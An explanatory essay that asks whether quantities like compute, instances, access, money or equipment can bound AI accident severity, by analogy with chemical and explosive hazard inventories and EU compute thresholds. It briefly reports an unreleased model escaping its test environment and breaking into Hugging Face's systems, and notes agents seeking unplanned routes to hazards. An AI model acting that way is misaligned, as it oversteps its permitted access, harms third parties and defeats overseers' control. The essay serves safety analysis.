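# What Could Limit the Severity of an AI Accident? Compute, Instances, Access, Money and Physical Equipment as Hazard Inventories

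## How the quantity of hazardous material limits an industrial accident

In industrial safety, a site's hazard inventory is the amount of dangerous material or stored energy that an accident could release, such as the tonnes of chlorine in a tank or explosive in a magazine. Severity is how much harm an accident does if it happens, regardless of how likely it was. Engineers and regulators use the inventory to reason about severity, partly because an inspector can measure it before anything goes wrong, without having to guess which valve will fail. AI systems now write software, move money and operate equipment, and they also have accidents, but they have no accepted equivalent of the hazard inventory. Candidates include the computation used to train a system, the number of copies running, the access people have granted it, the money it controls and the machinery it can move. Whether any of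 these can set an upper limit on severity depends on how well tonnage does so for a chemical plant, and it does so less well than people tend to assume.

A simple product connects the store to the harm:

severity = Q × f × h

Here Q is the inventory, f is the release fraction (the share of the inventory that escapes or reacts), and h is the harm per unit, for instance deaths per tonne. The release fraction cannot exceed 1 and is often well below it. *Quantification as a Means of Control of Toxic Hazards* (Marshall, 1982) gives the example of liquefied chlorine. When a tank spills, 25–30% of the liquid turns to gas at once, while the rest forms a pool at −34 °C and evaporates as it draws heat from its surroundings. (Some authorities double the 25–30% figure to allow for spray and warm ground.) Q and f together therefore put a firm limit on how much is released. Most of the difficulty comes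 from h, which the definitions do not limit.

### Energy and distance

An explosion converts chemical energy stored in the material into heat, pressure and motion, so it cannot release more energy than the material held. A kilogram of TNT holds about 4.6 megajoules, so a thousand tonnes hold about 4.6 million megajoules, roughly what a one-gigawatt power station delivers in an hour and a quarter.

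The calculated limit is valid only if the inventory includes all the energy the accident could release. Petrol gives off about ten times as much heat per kilogram as TNT, because it burns with oxygen from the air, so a fuel store has to be counted at its full heat of combustion. The inventory also has to include any nearby stock that the accident could set off, such as a neighbouring explosives magazine.

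Engineers compare explosives by their TNT equivalent, the mass of TNT that would produce the same blast. Giglio-Tos and Reisler (1970), in *Air Blast Studies of Large Ammonium Nitrate/Fuel Oil Explosions*, measured the pressures from two 20-ton charges and one 100-ton charge of ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil. They found that each ton of the mixture was equivalent to 0.83 tons of TNT.

With the TNT mass in hand, the next step is the scaled distance:

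Z = R / W^(1/3)

where R is the distance in metres and W the mass of TNT in kilograms. According to the cube-root law, also known as the Hopkinson–Cranz law, two charges of the same shape and composition produce the same peak pressure at the same Z. The reason is geometrical. A charge twice as wide in every direction holds eight times the mass, and the whole pattern of the blast stretches by a factor of two along with it. For 1,000 tonnes of TNT, W is a million kilograms and its cube root is 100, so whatever happens at Z = 20 happens 2 km away. For 8,000 tonnes the cube root is 200 and the distance is 4 km. Eight times the explosive buys twice the reach and four times the area.

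The US Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2024) lists the pressure and damage to expect at a series of scaled distances. Its figures give the following results for ordinary, unstrengthened buildings around the two stores.

| Scaled distance Z | Peak overpressure | Expected damage | Distance, 1,000 tonnes | Distance, 8,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.57 | 82.7 kPa | approaching total destruction | 360 m | 710 m |
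| 7.14 | 24 kPa | about half the replacement cost, or more | 710 m | 1.4 km |
| 11.9 | 11.7 kPa | about 10% of replacement cost | 1.2 km | 2.4 km |
| 19.8 | 6.2 kPa | about 5% of replacement cost | 2.0 km | 4.0 km |

A 1964 explosion at the Suffield range in Alberta shows how well this scaling works. Crews stacked 30,678 blocks of TNT into a hemisphere weighing 500 US tons (454 tonnes). Reisler, Keefer and Giglio-Tos (1966), in *Basic Air Blast Measurements from a 500-Ton TNT Detonation*, describe how they predicted the pressures from 273 data points recorded on earlier shots of 5, 20 and 100 tons. The cube root of the charge's mass in kilograms is about 77, so a gauge 442 m away stood at Z = 5.75, where they expected 34 kPa. The measured pressures compared well with the predictions in the low and moderate pressure regions, which are the ones that matter to a town outside the site.

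Interpolating between the first two rows of the table gives 35 kPa for the same gauge, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Swisdak explains in *Simplified Kingery Airblast Calculations*, a 1994 conference paper, that the American standard curve was fitted to four Canadian TNT shots of 5 to 500 tons, combined by cube-root scaling. The prediction made beforehand, from charges a fifth of the size and smaller, is a better test.

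The distances are still typical values. Swisdak warns that weather has a great influence where the pressure is low. In a later American test, an unexpected change in the wind 4–5 km up focused the blast from 4.8 kilotons of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil on the town of Carrizozo, New Mexico, 60 km away, and broke four large shop windows, according to *Damage distant airblast from MINOR SCALE*. Clancey (1982) treats clouds of flammable gas separately because their blast differs considerably from that of a solid explosive. The energy limit applies in any weather, and to gas clouds too.

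The Beirut explosion of August 2020 was far smaller than the quantity of material allowed. Officials put the ammonium nitrate in the port warehouse at 2,750 tonnes. If all of it had performed as well as ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil, a stronger explosive, the yield would have been about 2,280 tonnes of TNT. Rigby, Lodge, Alotaibi and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion using video footage*, timed the arrival of the blast at 38 positions in 16 videos. Their best estimate was 500 tonnes of TNT, with 1,120 as a reasonable upper limit. *Beirut explosion* (2020), a study of the fireball, cites other estimates between 300 and 1,100 tonnes. The videos don't show whether part of the stock failed to detonate or some of the declared tonnage was gone before the fire. The declared tonnage still gave a valid ceiling on the blast, but that ceiling was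 between two and eight times the estimated yield.

### Deaths per tonne

Tonnage limits the energy an explosion can release and, through the cube-root law, gives a fair idea of the area affected, but it doesn't determine how many people are in that area. The Suffield charge and the Beirut explosion were, on the best estimate, about the same size. The Suffield charge was set off on an instrumented prairie test range, while the Beirut explosion happened beside a city and killed more than 200 people, according to Chemistry World's *New analysis puts more accurate figure on size* (2021).

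V. C. Marshall, a safety specialist at the University of Bradford, tried to express the link between the quantity of hazardous material and deaths as a single number, the mortality index, which is deaths per tonne. *Using historic accident data to estimate the potential fatalities* (Najjar, 2007), a thesis on chemical accidents, traces the idea to wartime assessments of the bombing of Germany and credits Marshall with first applying it to chemical hazards, in 1977. For explosives, the index depends on the mass of the explosive and the population density.

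Under the scaling law, an explosion harms fewer people per tonne as the mass grows. The Department of Defense expects severe injuries or death within a scaled distance of Z = 3.57. At 4,000 people per square kilometre, a density Marshall takes from a British study of Canvey Island, about 16 people would be that close to an explosion of one tonne of TNT. For a thousand tonnes, the number would be about 1,600, or 1.6 per tonne. Real accidents have killed somewhat fewer people per tonne. The Beirut explosion killed roughly 0.4 people per tonne of TNT equivalent, on the best estimate of its yield. The Halifax explosion of 1917 killed about 1,800 people, or 0.6 per tonne, based on the yield of nearly 3 kilotons given in BBC's *Beirut blast was 'historically' powerful*.

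For toxic gases, Marshall did not find that deaths per tonne varied with mass in this way, so each substance has a single figure. Najjar lists 0.5 deaths per tonne for chlorine, 0.02 to 0.052 for ammonia, 0.8 for mustard gas and 12.5 for methyl isocyanate, the pesticide ingredient that escaped at Bhopal in 1984. In the 1982 paper, Marshall uses a lower value for chlorine, about 0.3, with nearly all the deaths among plant employees.

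These figures are averages over past accidents, and single events can differ widely from them. In the April 1915 gas attack at Ypres, 166 tonnes of chlorine killed about 5,000 unprotected soldiers, or 30 per tonne, which is a hundred times the industrial figure. At Bhopal, 3,000–7,000 people died immediately, according to the National Academies' *Terrorism and the Chemical Infrastructure* (2006). The release is commonly estimated at about 40 tonnes, which gives 75 to 175 deaths per tonne, at least six times the index for the same substance.

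Marshall calculates a theoretical upper bound on deaths from chlorine, rather than an average. About 150 milligrams has an even chance of killing an adult, so a tonne could in theory kill some 3.5 million people. That ceiling is about ten million times the industrial average and is useless for planning, because no accident delivers the gas to its victims in measured doses. The death toll depends on the energy available to spread the poison. A gas liquefied under pressure has plenty, while a solid at room temperature has almost none. In 1976 a burst column at Manfredonia in Italy scattered about ten tonnes of arsenic oxides over ten square kilometres, and nobody died.

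The answer also depends on the kind of harm counted. The release of perhaps two or three kilograms of dioxin at Seveso, also in 1976, killed no one, but it forced 733 people from their homes and cost about £70 million. Marshall calculates that this comes to tens of millions of pounds per kilogram.

The index performs poorly even as a forecast. Najjar reports that in 2001 Vilchez and colleagues applied Marshall's relations to 352 recorded explosions and found that they had little predictive value. They blamed variation in population density and inaccurate records, since databases often list a different tonnage from the one that exploded. In the product above, this means that h varied and f was unknown. Najjar's own relations, fitted to accident data from around the world, also need other factors to predict well.

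### Legal thresholds and smaller stocks

Regulators can use the quantity of hazardous material to decide which sites need scrutiny, without forecasting deaths. The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 covers more than 12,000 establishments, selected by the quantity of dangerous substances that are or could be present. For chlorine, the lower tier of duties starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25. For ammonia, the thresholds are 50 and 200 tonnes. A site with 150 kilograms of methyl isocyanate is in the upper tier. A further rule covers sites that hold several substances, each below its own threshold. Every operator above the lower threshold must notify the authorities of its stock and adopt an accident-prevention policy. Upper-tier operators must also write a safety report and emergency plans. None of these thresholds caps what a site may hold.

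Setting thresholds means deciding how many tonnes of one substance are as bad as a tonne of another. At the upper tier, one tonne of chlorine counts as much as eight tonnes of ammonia. The ratio is about 15 based on the accident record in Marshall and about 200 based on laboratory toxicity, so the law is closer to the accident record. The draft of the first Seveso directive set thresholds of 50 tonnes for chlorine and one kilogram for mustard gas, which treated mustard gas as 50,000 times as dangerous. Marshall saw nothing in the history of either substance to justify this. The alternative in the 1982 paper was to control only poisons held under pressure, and to measure them in lethal doses instead of tonnes. Marshall did think the thresholds for chlorine and ammonia were sensible. Releasing the full threshold quantity of either would kill roughly 10 to 50 people.

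Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, drew a more direct conclusion from the same arithmetic in his 1978 paper on the lessons of the Flixborough disaster, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Most plant safety measures add equipment to control a hazard, such as relief valves and scrubbers, and any of it may fail when it is needed. Keeping less hazardous material on the site reduces the amount that can leak, even if all of that equipment fails.

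A plant can keep less hazardous material on site without producing less. Najjar gives the example of offshore oil platforms, where hydrocyclones (devices that separate oil and water by spinning them) can hold a tenth as much fluid as conventional equipment because the fluid passes through in seconds instead of minutes. Kletz's other principles reduce the remaining factors. Using a safer substance lowers h. Storing the substance under milder conditions lowers f, as when ammonia is chilled so that it can be kept at atmospheric pressure instead of in a pressure vessel.

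How much a smaller stock reduces harm depends on the substance. If deaths per tonne of a toxic gas are constant, halving the stock halves the expected toll of a full release. Halving a store of explosives shortens the distance at which a blast does a given level of damage by only about a fifth, and shrinks the area within that distance by 37%.

### Basic AI terms

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which its developer adjusts by training it on data. After training, anyone who has the numbers can copy them like any other file. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier steps it can draw on. A *tool* is anything outside the model that it can use to get information or to act, such as a web search, a payment service or the controls of a pump. An *agent* is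 a model connected to tools and set to work on a goal over many steps, choosing each step based on the last with little or no human direction. A *deployment* is everything an organisation sets up to use a model, including its instances, tools, permissions, funds and equipment. If a shop runs fifty instances of one model to answer complaints, and each can issue refunds, all fifty belong to one deployment. The deployment is the closest equivalent to the chemical engineer's site.

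## What a quantity must satisfy to limit severity

For an inventory to cap the severity of an AI accident, this inequality has to hold:

S ≤ k × Q

In the inequality S ≤ k × Q, S is the severity, Q is the inventory, and k is the greatest harm that one unit of Q could do. The inequality follows from the product for chemical sites, Q × f × h, because the release fraction f cannot exceed 1 and the harm per unit h cannot exceed k. Each kind of harm needs its own k, since a ceiling on deaths would not have indicated the cost of the dioxin release at Seveso.

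Proxies, legal triggers and multipliers resemble limits on severity but are weaker. A proxy tends to rise with severity but doesn't limit it, so it can have many exceptions and still be useful, whereas one counterexample refutes a limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats the capability scores that AI developers publish as proxies, because they are inputs to an estimate of harm and are not in units of harm. A legal trigger, such as a Seveso threshold, is an amount at which duties begin, and a site may hold far more. A multiplier scales the harm from something else. A site with twice as many chlorine tanks can release twice as much chlorine, but the number of tanks doesn't set a limit unless we also know how much each tank holds.

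Ordinary severity ratings are not bounds either. *Hazard Severity*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, defines severity as the worst credible consequence of a hazard if nobody intervenes. Someone has to judge which consequences are credible, and the rating is usually a category, such as "critical" or "marginal", instead of a number.

A true bound would be especially useful for AI. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. They think such guarantees are hard to give for AI because nobody can tell from a model's internals what it will do. An inventory limit would avoid that difficulty because checking it wouldn't require predicting the model's behavior, just as an inspector can check how much an explosives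 store holds without knowing what might set it off.

### Deriving the five tests

Suppose an accident does harm in three ways. It releases an amount q of the stock that the inspector counted, with harm h per unit. It sets off some other stock, an amount q′ with harm h′ per unit. It also does some harm S₀ that draws on no stock at all. Then

S = h × q + h′ × q′ + S₀

We need four assumptions to get from here to S ≤ k × Q. *Necessity* means that severe harm has to draw on Q, so S₀ is negligible. At an explosives store, for example, the harm from someone falling off a ladder is small compared with k × Q. *Separation* means that the accident does not release stocks elsewhere, so q′ is zero. *Closure* means that the stock cannot grow during the accident, so q is at most the Q that the inspector counted. *Capped conversion* means that h has a known maximum, k.

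The inequality is true if the first four tests are met, but using it also requires a fifth, *measurability*. An outsider must be able to determine Q beforehand without taking the operator's word for it.

Redrawing the boundary to include nearby hazards can sometimes fix a failure of separation. For example, an inspector can also count the explosives in a neighbouring magazine. This works as long as the chain of connected hazards has a known end.

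### A store, a match, a dam gate and a germ

An isolated explosives store passes all five tests. A blast needs the explosive, a fire doesn't create more of it, and an inspector can count the crates. The store must be isolated because it passes the separation test only if it is far enough from other explosives. If severity is measured in energy, k is 4.6 megajoules per kilogram of TNT. If it is measured in deaths, k depends on who is nearby, so the inspector needs a map as well as the stock ledger.

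A match holds about a kilojoule of energy, enough to burn a finger. A hectare of forest with ten tonnes of dry fuel holds about 180 million times as much. The match's energy is easy to measure, cannot grow, and can do only limited damage directly. It fails only the separation requirement, because the match can ignite the forest, but that failure is enough to make its energy useless as a limit on severity. The fuel out to the nearest firebreak sets the limit instead.

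The energy used by the controller of a dam gate also fails separation. A reservoir of 100 million cubic metres, with the water on average 50 m above the valley floor, stores about 49 million megajoules, equal to some 10,700 tonnes of TNT. A 20-kilowatt motor that opens the gate in ten minutes uses 12 megajoules. The controller's energy use fails necessity too, because the controller can cause a disaster without using any energy, by leaving the gate shut during a flood until the water runs over the top and the dam gives way. The water can be counted instead, but the amount released depends on the type of failure. A wrongly opened gate releases only the water above its sill, while a collapsing dam can release the whole reservoir and whatever the river is still bringing in.

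A self-replicating pathogen fails the closure condition because its quantity grows after release. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth generation. Releasing enough to cause a thousand initial cases would produce that number only about ten generations sooner. The amount released affects when the epidemic peaks but has little effect on its size, which depends on how many people can catch the disease. The amount is also difficult to measure, because a quantity too small to notice may be enough to start an epidemic.

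| Case | Quantity counted | Necessity | Closure | Capped conversion | Separation | Measurability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated explosives store | mass of explosive | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Match in a dry forest | energy in the match | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Dam-gate controller | energy the controller and motor use | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Self-replicating pathogen | organisms released | yes | no | yes | yes | doubtful |

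### Trigger and charge

The match and the gate controller are triggers, which start or steer a release. The wood and the water are the charge, which does the damage. Halving the charge reduces the damage, but halving the trigger may not, since half a match can still burn down the forest. The fire keeps going without the match, whereas an operator who notices the open gate can close it, so the harm from the flood also depends on how long it takes to notice and close the gate.

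By this test, software is a trigger. IEEE gives the example of a fault that causes an overdose in an infusion pump, which drips medicine into a patient, but does little harm in an office printer. Loading less drug into the pump would limit the size of the overdose, whereas shortening the program or halving the chip's electricity use would not reduce it.

This is why a general-purpose model is so hard to assess on its own. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the risk of such models is intractable to evaluate without a defined operating envelope, because they have too many possible uses. Khlaaf proposes borrowing a method from self-driving cars, whose developers specify the conditions, such as roads and weather, in which the car should work properly. The equivalent for an inventory is to measure a deployment, where somebody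 can list what the model is connected to.

The list may not stay fixed, though. A gate controller can move only the gates it is wired to, but an AI agent that meets an obstacle may look for another route, and that route may lead to a hazard inventory that nobody counted. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that an AI system can find and exploit ways to fail that its designers never considered. It compares assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Closure and separation are therefore the tests to worry about most with AI.

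### Accidents as unwanted transfers of energy

The idea that a physical quantity underlies all accidents is older than the Seveso rules. *Injuries are not accidents*, a history of injury prevention, dates the modern approach to De Haven's 1942 work on energy exchange in collisions. According to *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, the psychologist James Gibson (1961) and the physician William Haddon (1966) turned this into a general theory of accidents as unwanted transfers or releases of energy.

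Haddon drew practical conclusions in a 1973 paper, *Energy damage and ten countermeasure strategies*. The strategies, which *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* summarises, match the factors in the chemical engineer's product fairly well. Not making gunpowder reduces Q, as does building cars with a lower top speed. A safety catch on a gun reduces f. Barriers, and treatments that make people more resistant to injury, reduce h.

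For bodily injury, the theory comes close to showing that a transfer of energy is necessary. *Developing a Fundamental Theoretical Definition for Athletic Injury* argues that without one, no ligament can tear and no bone can break, so there can be no injury. This covers burns, crashes and explosions, but not someone who suffocates in a room full of nitrogen or a patient whose ventilator loses power. Energy theorists include such cases by adding "interference with the normal flow of energy" to the definition. The theory can then explain these cases, but it can't limit their severity, because the harm comes from something missing and there is no stock of energy whose size could set the limit.

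The theory also leaves k largely unspecified. Haddon's definition of damaging energy includes the rate of transfer as well as the amount, and De Haven studied people who survived falls of up to 150 feet (46 m). A 70 kg person falling from that height lands with about 31 kilojoules of energy, as much as in seven grams of TNT. The same energy can be fatal or survivable, depending on how quickly the body stops and which parts take the force.

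### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks accident models should not start with energy. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson argues that the common models assume an uncontrolled release of energy, but that dependence on computers means missing or incorrect information can also cause serious losses.

One of the paper's examples is the American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, killing 159 people. The pilot meant to steer towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which the approach chart labelled "R". In the flight computer, "R" called up a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Information fails the test of capped conversion badly, because no one can state the most harm that a single letter could cause.

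Another example is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and of cooling water. The programmers were told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred. A signal reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer held the water at a low rate, as specified, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere, even though no component had failed.

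Leveson concludes that safety is a problem of control. An accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint that the system needs, such as a maximum pressure. Software makes constraints harder to enforce because it removes the physical limits that used to keep designs simple enough to understand. More than twenty years later, Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) still defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, and explicitly not by the probability and severity of failures. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies the approach to AI. Like Leveson's definition of risk, its definition of an unsafe AI system does not include an inventory. It defines such a system as one that displays, or is subject to, inadequate control that harms people or the environment.

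The best reply is that control affects whether an accident happens, while inventory limits how severe it can be. In the English reactor, a flaw in the control logic let the contents escape, and the size of the vessel limited how much could escape. Leveson's account of Bhopal also strengthens the case for limiting inventories. Leveson argues that years of cost cutting had left the plant in such a state that if a worker had not left out a safety disk while washing the pipes, something else would have set off the disaster. When there are too many possible triggers to remove, it makes sense to reduce the amount of hazardous material. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper on the website of Leveson's group, lists replacing hazardous materials with harmless ones among the most effective safety measures, so the two views differ less in practice than in theory.

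The reply is only partial, because even a competent inspector can miscount. An explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands in 2014 is an example. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. A test had once proved this, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had repeated the test. The two did react, gas built up faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor burst. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell plants. An inspector who counted only the reactions thought possible would have set the ceiling too low. Counting the ethylbenzene at its full heat of combustion, like petrol, would have given a valid ceiling, because the energy was in the vessel all along.

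Information is harder to inventory. For the Cali crash, we can count what the wrong letter put at risk, one aircraft and the people on board, rather than the letters themselves. The inventory then consists of things that could be lost instead of things that could do damage. This works when someone can list everything the information might affect. An error in a navigation database that every airline uses would put far more than one aircraft at risk, and there is no obvious limit to what false information could affect as people pass it on.

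### An "energy level" for AI systems

At least one work has tried to apply the energy idea directly to AI. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Louisville, starts from the premise that the harm current AI can do is limited to the power people put directly in its control. It assigns every AI system an energy level, defined as "the amount of energy available to or produced by the system". Household appliances, computers and anything that runs on a battery are low; transport, mining and small factories are medium; and space travel, nuclear power and some chemical plants are high.

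Williams combines this with the "knowledge gap", which is how far use of a technology has outpaced understanding of it. A lookup table converts the pair into a letter for the amount of damage (low, medium, high or catastrophic) and a number for the most distant victims (1 for operators, 2 for other staff and users, 3 for bystanders and 4 for future generations). Analysts repeat this for each target, meaning each thing the AI can affect. Williams also gives each target a separate "maximum damage", and tries the scheme on a robot vacuum cleaner, on HAL 9000 (the ship's computer that kills crew members in *2001: A Space Odyssey*), and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016.

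| System and target | Energy level | Knowledge gap | Maximum damage | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba, movement | low | low | $200 | L2 |
| HAL, life support | low | low | $10 billion and 4 lives | L2 |
| HAL, navigation | medium | low | $10 billion and 4 lives | M3 |
| HAL, conversation with the crew | low | high | $5 billion | M4 |
| Tay, posts on Twitter | low | medium | loss of reputation | L2 |

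HAL's control of the air supply gets the same rating as a vacuum cleaner, although it could kill the whole crew. This is another example of the necessity problem, because cutting off someone's air takes very little energy. HAL's conversation gets a worse rating than its control of life support, entirely because of the knowledge gap.

Williams doesn't say how many joules separate low from medium, or how much harm a joule can do, so there is no Q to measure and no k. The definition also doesn't specify where the system ends. In the thesis's chemical plant example, the AI's target could be the signal inside the computer, the valve, the flow through the valve or the reaction downstream. The signal is a low-energy target, but the reaction may be a high-energy one. Repeating the analysis for each target is a reasonable way to look for the charge, but the analyst has to know when to stop.

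The maximum damage figure comes closer to a bound, and Williams calls it a cap. To estimate it, the analyst imagines a hostile person taking control of the target and doing as much harm as possible. Williams admits that the answer is hard to predict. For the cooling system of a nuclear plant, it could be a lost day of production, a ruined core or harm to millions of people, depending on how many backups the analyst assumes will work. Even the vacuum cleaner was hard to assess. Williams puts its maximum damage at a few hundred dollars, then reports in a footnote that a similar robot caught the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. An analyst using an energy calculation would not have made that mistake, but the calculation would not have helped much either, because the battery in such a robot stores roughly 100 kilojoules, about three times the energy of the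 46-metre fall.

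## Training compute

Training compute is the only one of the five candidates that legislators already use as a threshold. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

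### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the computer runs the model forwards to predict what comes next. This takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, the parameters being the numbers that training adjusts. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

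C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites, is 3.8 × 10^25, or about 4% more.

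The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter to process every token, but many recent models use only some of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. With 37 billion parameters and the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, which matches the developer's figure. With all 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high. An outsider who knew only the total parameter count would wrongly conclude that the model exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

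Developers can also start from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The hardware formula multiplies four numbers:

C = G × L × H × U

where G is the number of processors, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP/s and U their utilisation, the share of that peak they actually reached. Meta reported about 31 million processor-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, on chips with a peak of roughly 989 trillion FLOP/s. The two methods agree if the chips averaged about 34% of their peak.

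Utilisation is the hardest of the four to estimate. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, follows the Commission's hardware method and gives a separate utilisation for each stage of training. Utilisation was 85%, give or take 1.2 percentage points, for continued training on text. It was 35%, give or take 16.5 points, for the first stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. The developers measured these values on a small model and used them to estimate the compute for a larger one. The spread for the reinforcement learning stage is nearly half the value, whereas the Commission wants the total compute estimate to be accurate to within 30%.

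Sources also differ on which compute to include in the total. The European Commission asks providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, the operations for all 100 count, unless the data are public. Safety tests do not count, nor do failed experiments that only taught the researchers something. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They argue that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute, and that re-measuring after every adjustment would be extremely burdensome. Their argument is somewhat weakened by estimates they also cite, which suggest that such later work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

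Outsiders can do the same arithmetic if the developer publishes the parameter and token counts. Otherwise, they need the hardware records. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. European law still relies mainly on the developer, who must send the Commission an estimate to two significant figures and explain how they made it. Since companies allocate hardware well in advance, the Commission expects the estimate before the main training run begins.

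### Thresholds in law

| Rule | Training compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, indicative sign of a general-purpose model | more than 10^23 FLOP | in force |
| EU AI Act, presumption of "high-impact capabilities" | more than 10^25 FLOP | in force |
| California's SB 53, definition of a frontier model | more than 10^26 operations | in force |
| US Executive Order 14110, reporting | more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | revoked |

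Llama 3.1 405B is almost four times over the EU's 10^25 line and well under California's. DeepSeek-V3 is below both.

A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls into the AI Act's class of models "with systemic risk". Like the Seveso thresholds, this threshold triggers legal duties. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. A provider can seek an exception by showing that a model above the threshold lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

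The EU has kept the threshold at 10^25 despite pressure to change it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, though Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law that the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing calls the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the European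 Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, still has 10^25.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Later that month it confirmed that it had sent providers its first requests for information. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese news site, notes that the Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, so it is unclear whether they cover a model still being tested. That summer an OpenAI model that had never been on sale had escaped from its test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The commentary also notes that California adds the compute for retraining to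 a model's total, and that an Illinois law names development as well as deployment. The main disclosure duties in both states still start at deployment.

### The other criteria in Annex XIII

When the Commission designates a model individually, it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, and compute is only one of them. The table below condenses the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The last column is an interpretation.

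| Point | Criterion | What it mostly describes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | number of parameters | the model |
| (b) | quality or size of the data set | how the developer made it |
| (c) | training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training | how the developer made it |
| (d) | kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | the model |
| (e) | test results, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and the tools it has access to | partly the model, partly the deployment |
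| (f) | reach, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | the deployments |
| (g) | number of registered end-users | the deployments |

The annex does not weight its criteria, and according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the decision should rest on an overall assessment. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The number of users can matter even for an unremarkable model. The EU's in-house research centre, the JRC, has proposed a way to measure reach because some risks, such as those from biased answers, grow with use whether or not a model is technically advanced.

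Points (e) to (g) come much closer to a hazard inventory than compute does, but the Commission applies them to a model, and each business that deploys the model can connect it to different tools. A single entry for "the tools it has access to" can list what the developer built the model to use, but an inspector can't learn from it which tools a particular business has connected.

### Compute as a first filter

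Heim and Koessler argue for using training compute as an inexpensive initial filter to pick out the models worth examining closely. A regulator can calculate it before the model is trained. Developers also can't easily evade a threshold by using less compute, because with the same methods they would get a weaker model. Training costs rise with compute. At 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler put the processor time at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold leaves small firms alone. They compare such a threshold to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks.

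Heim and Koessler call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss (the model's average prediction error), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. In one respect, greater capability could even reduce the risk of accidents. Heim and Koessler observe that more capable models tend to be more accurate and harder to trick, which makes failures less likely, but that people also trust them with more. They say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

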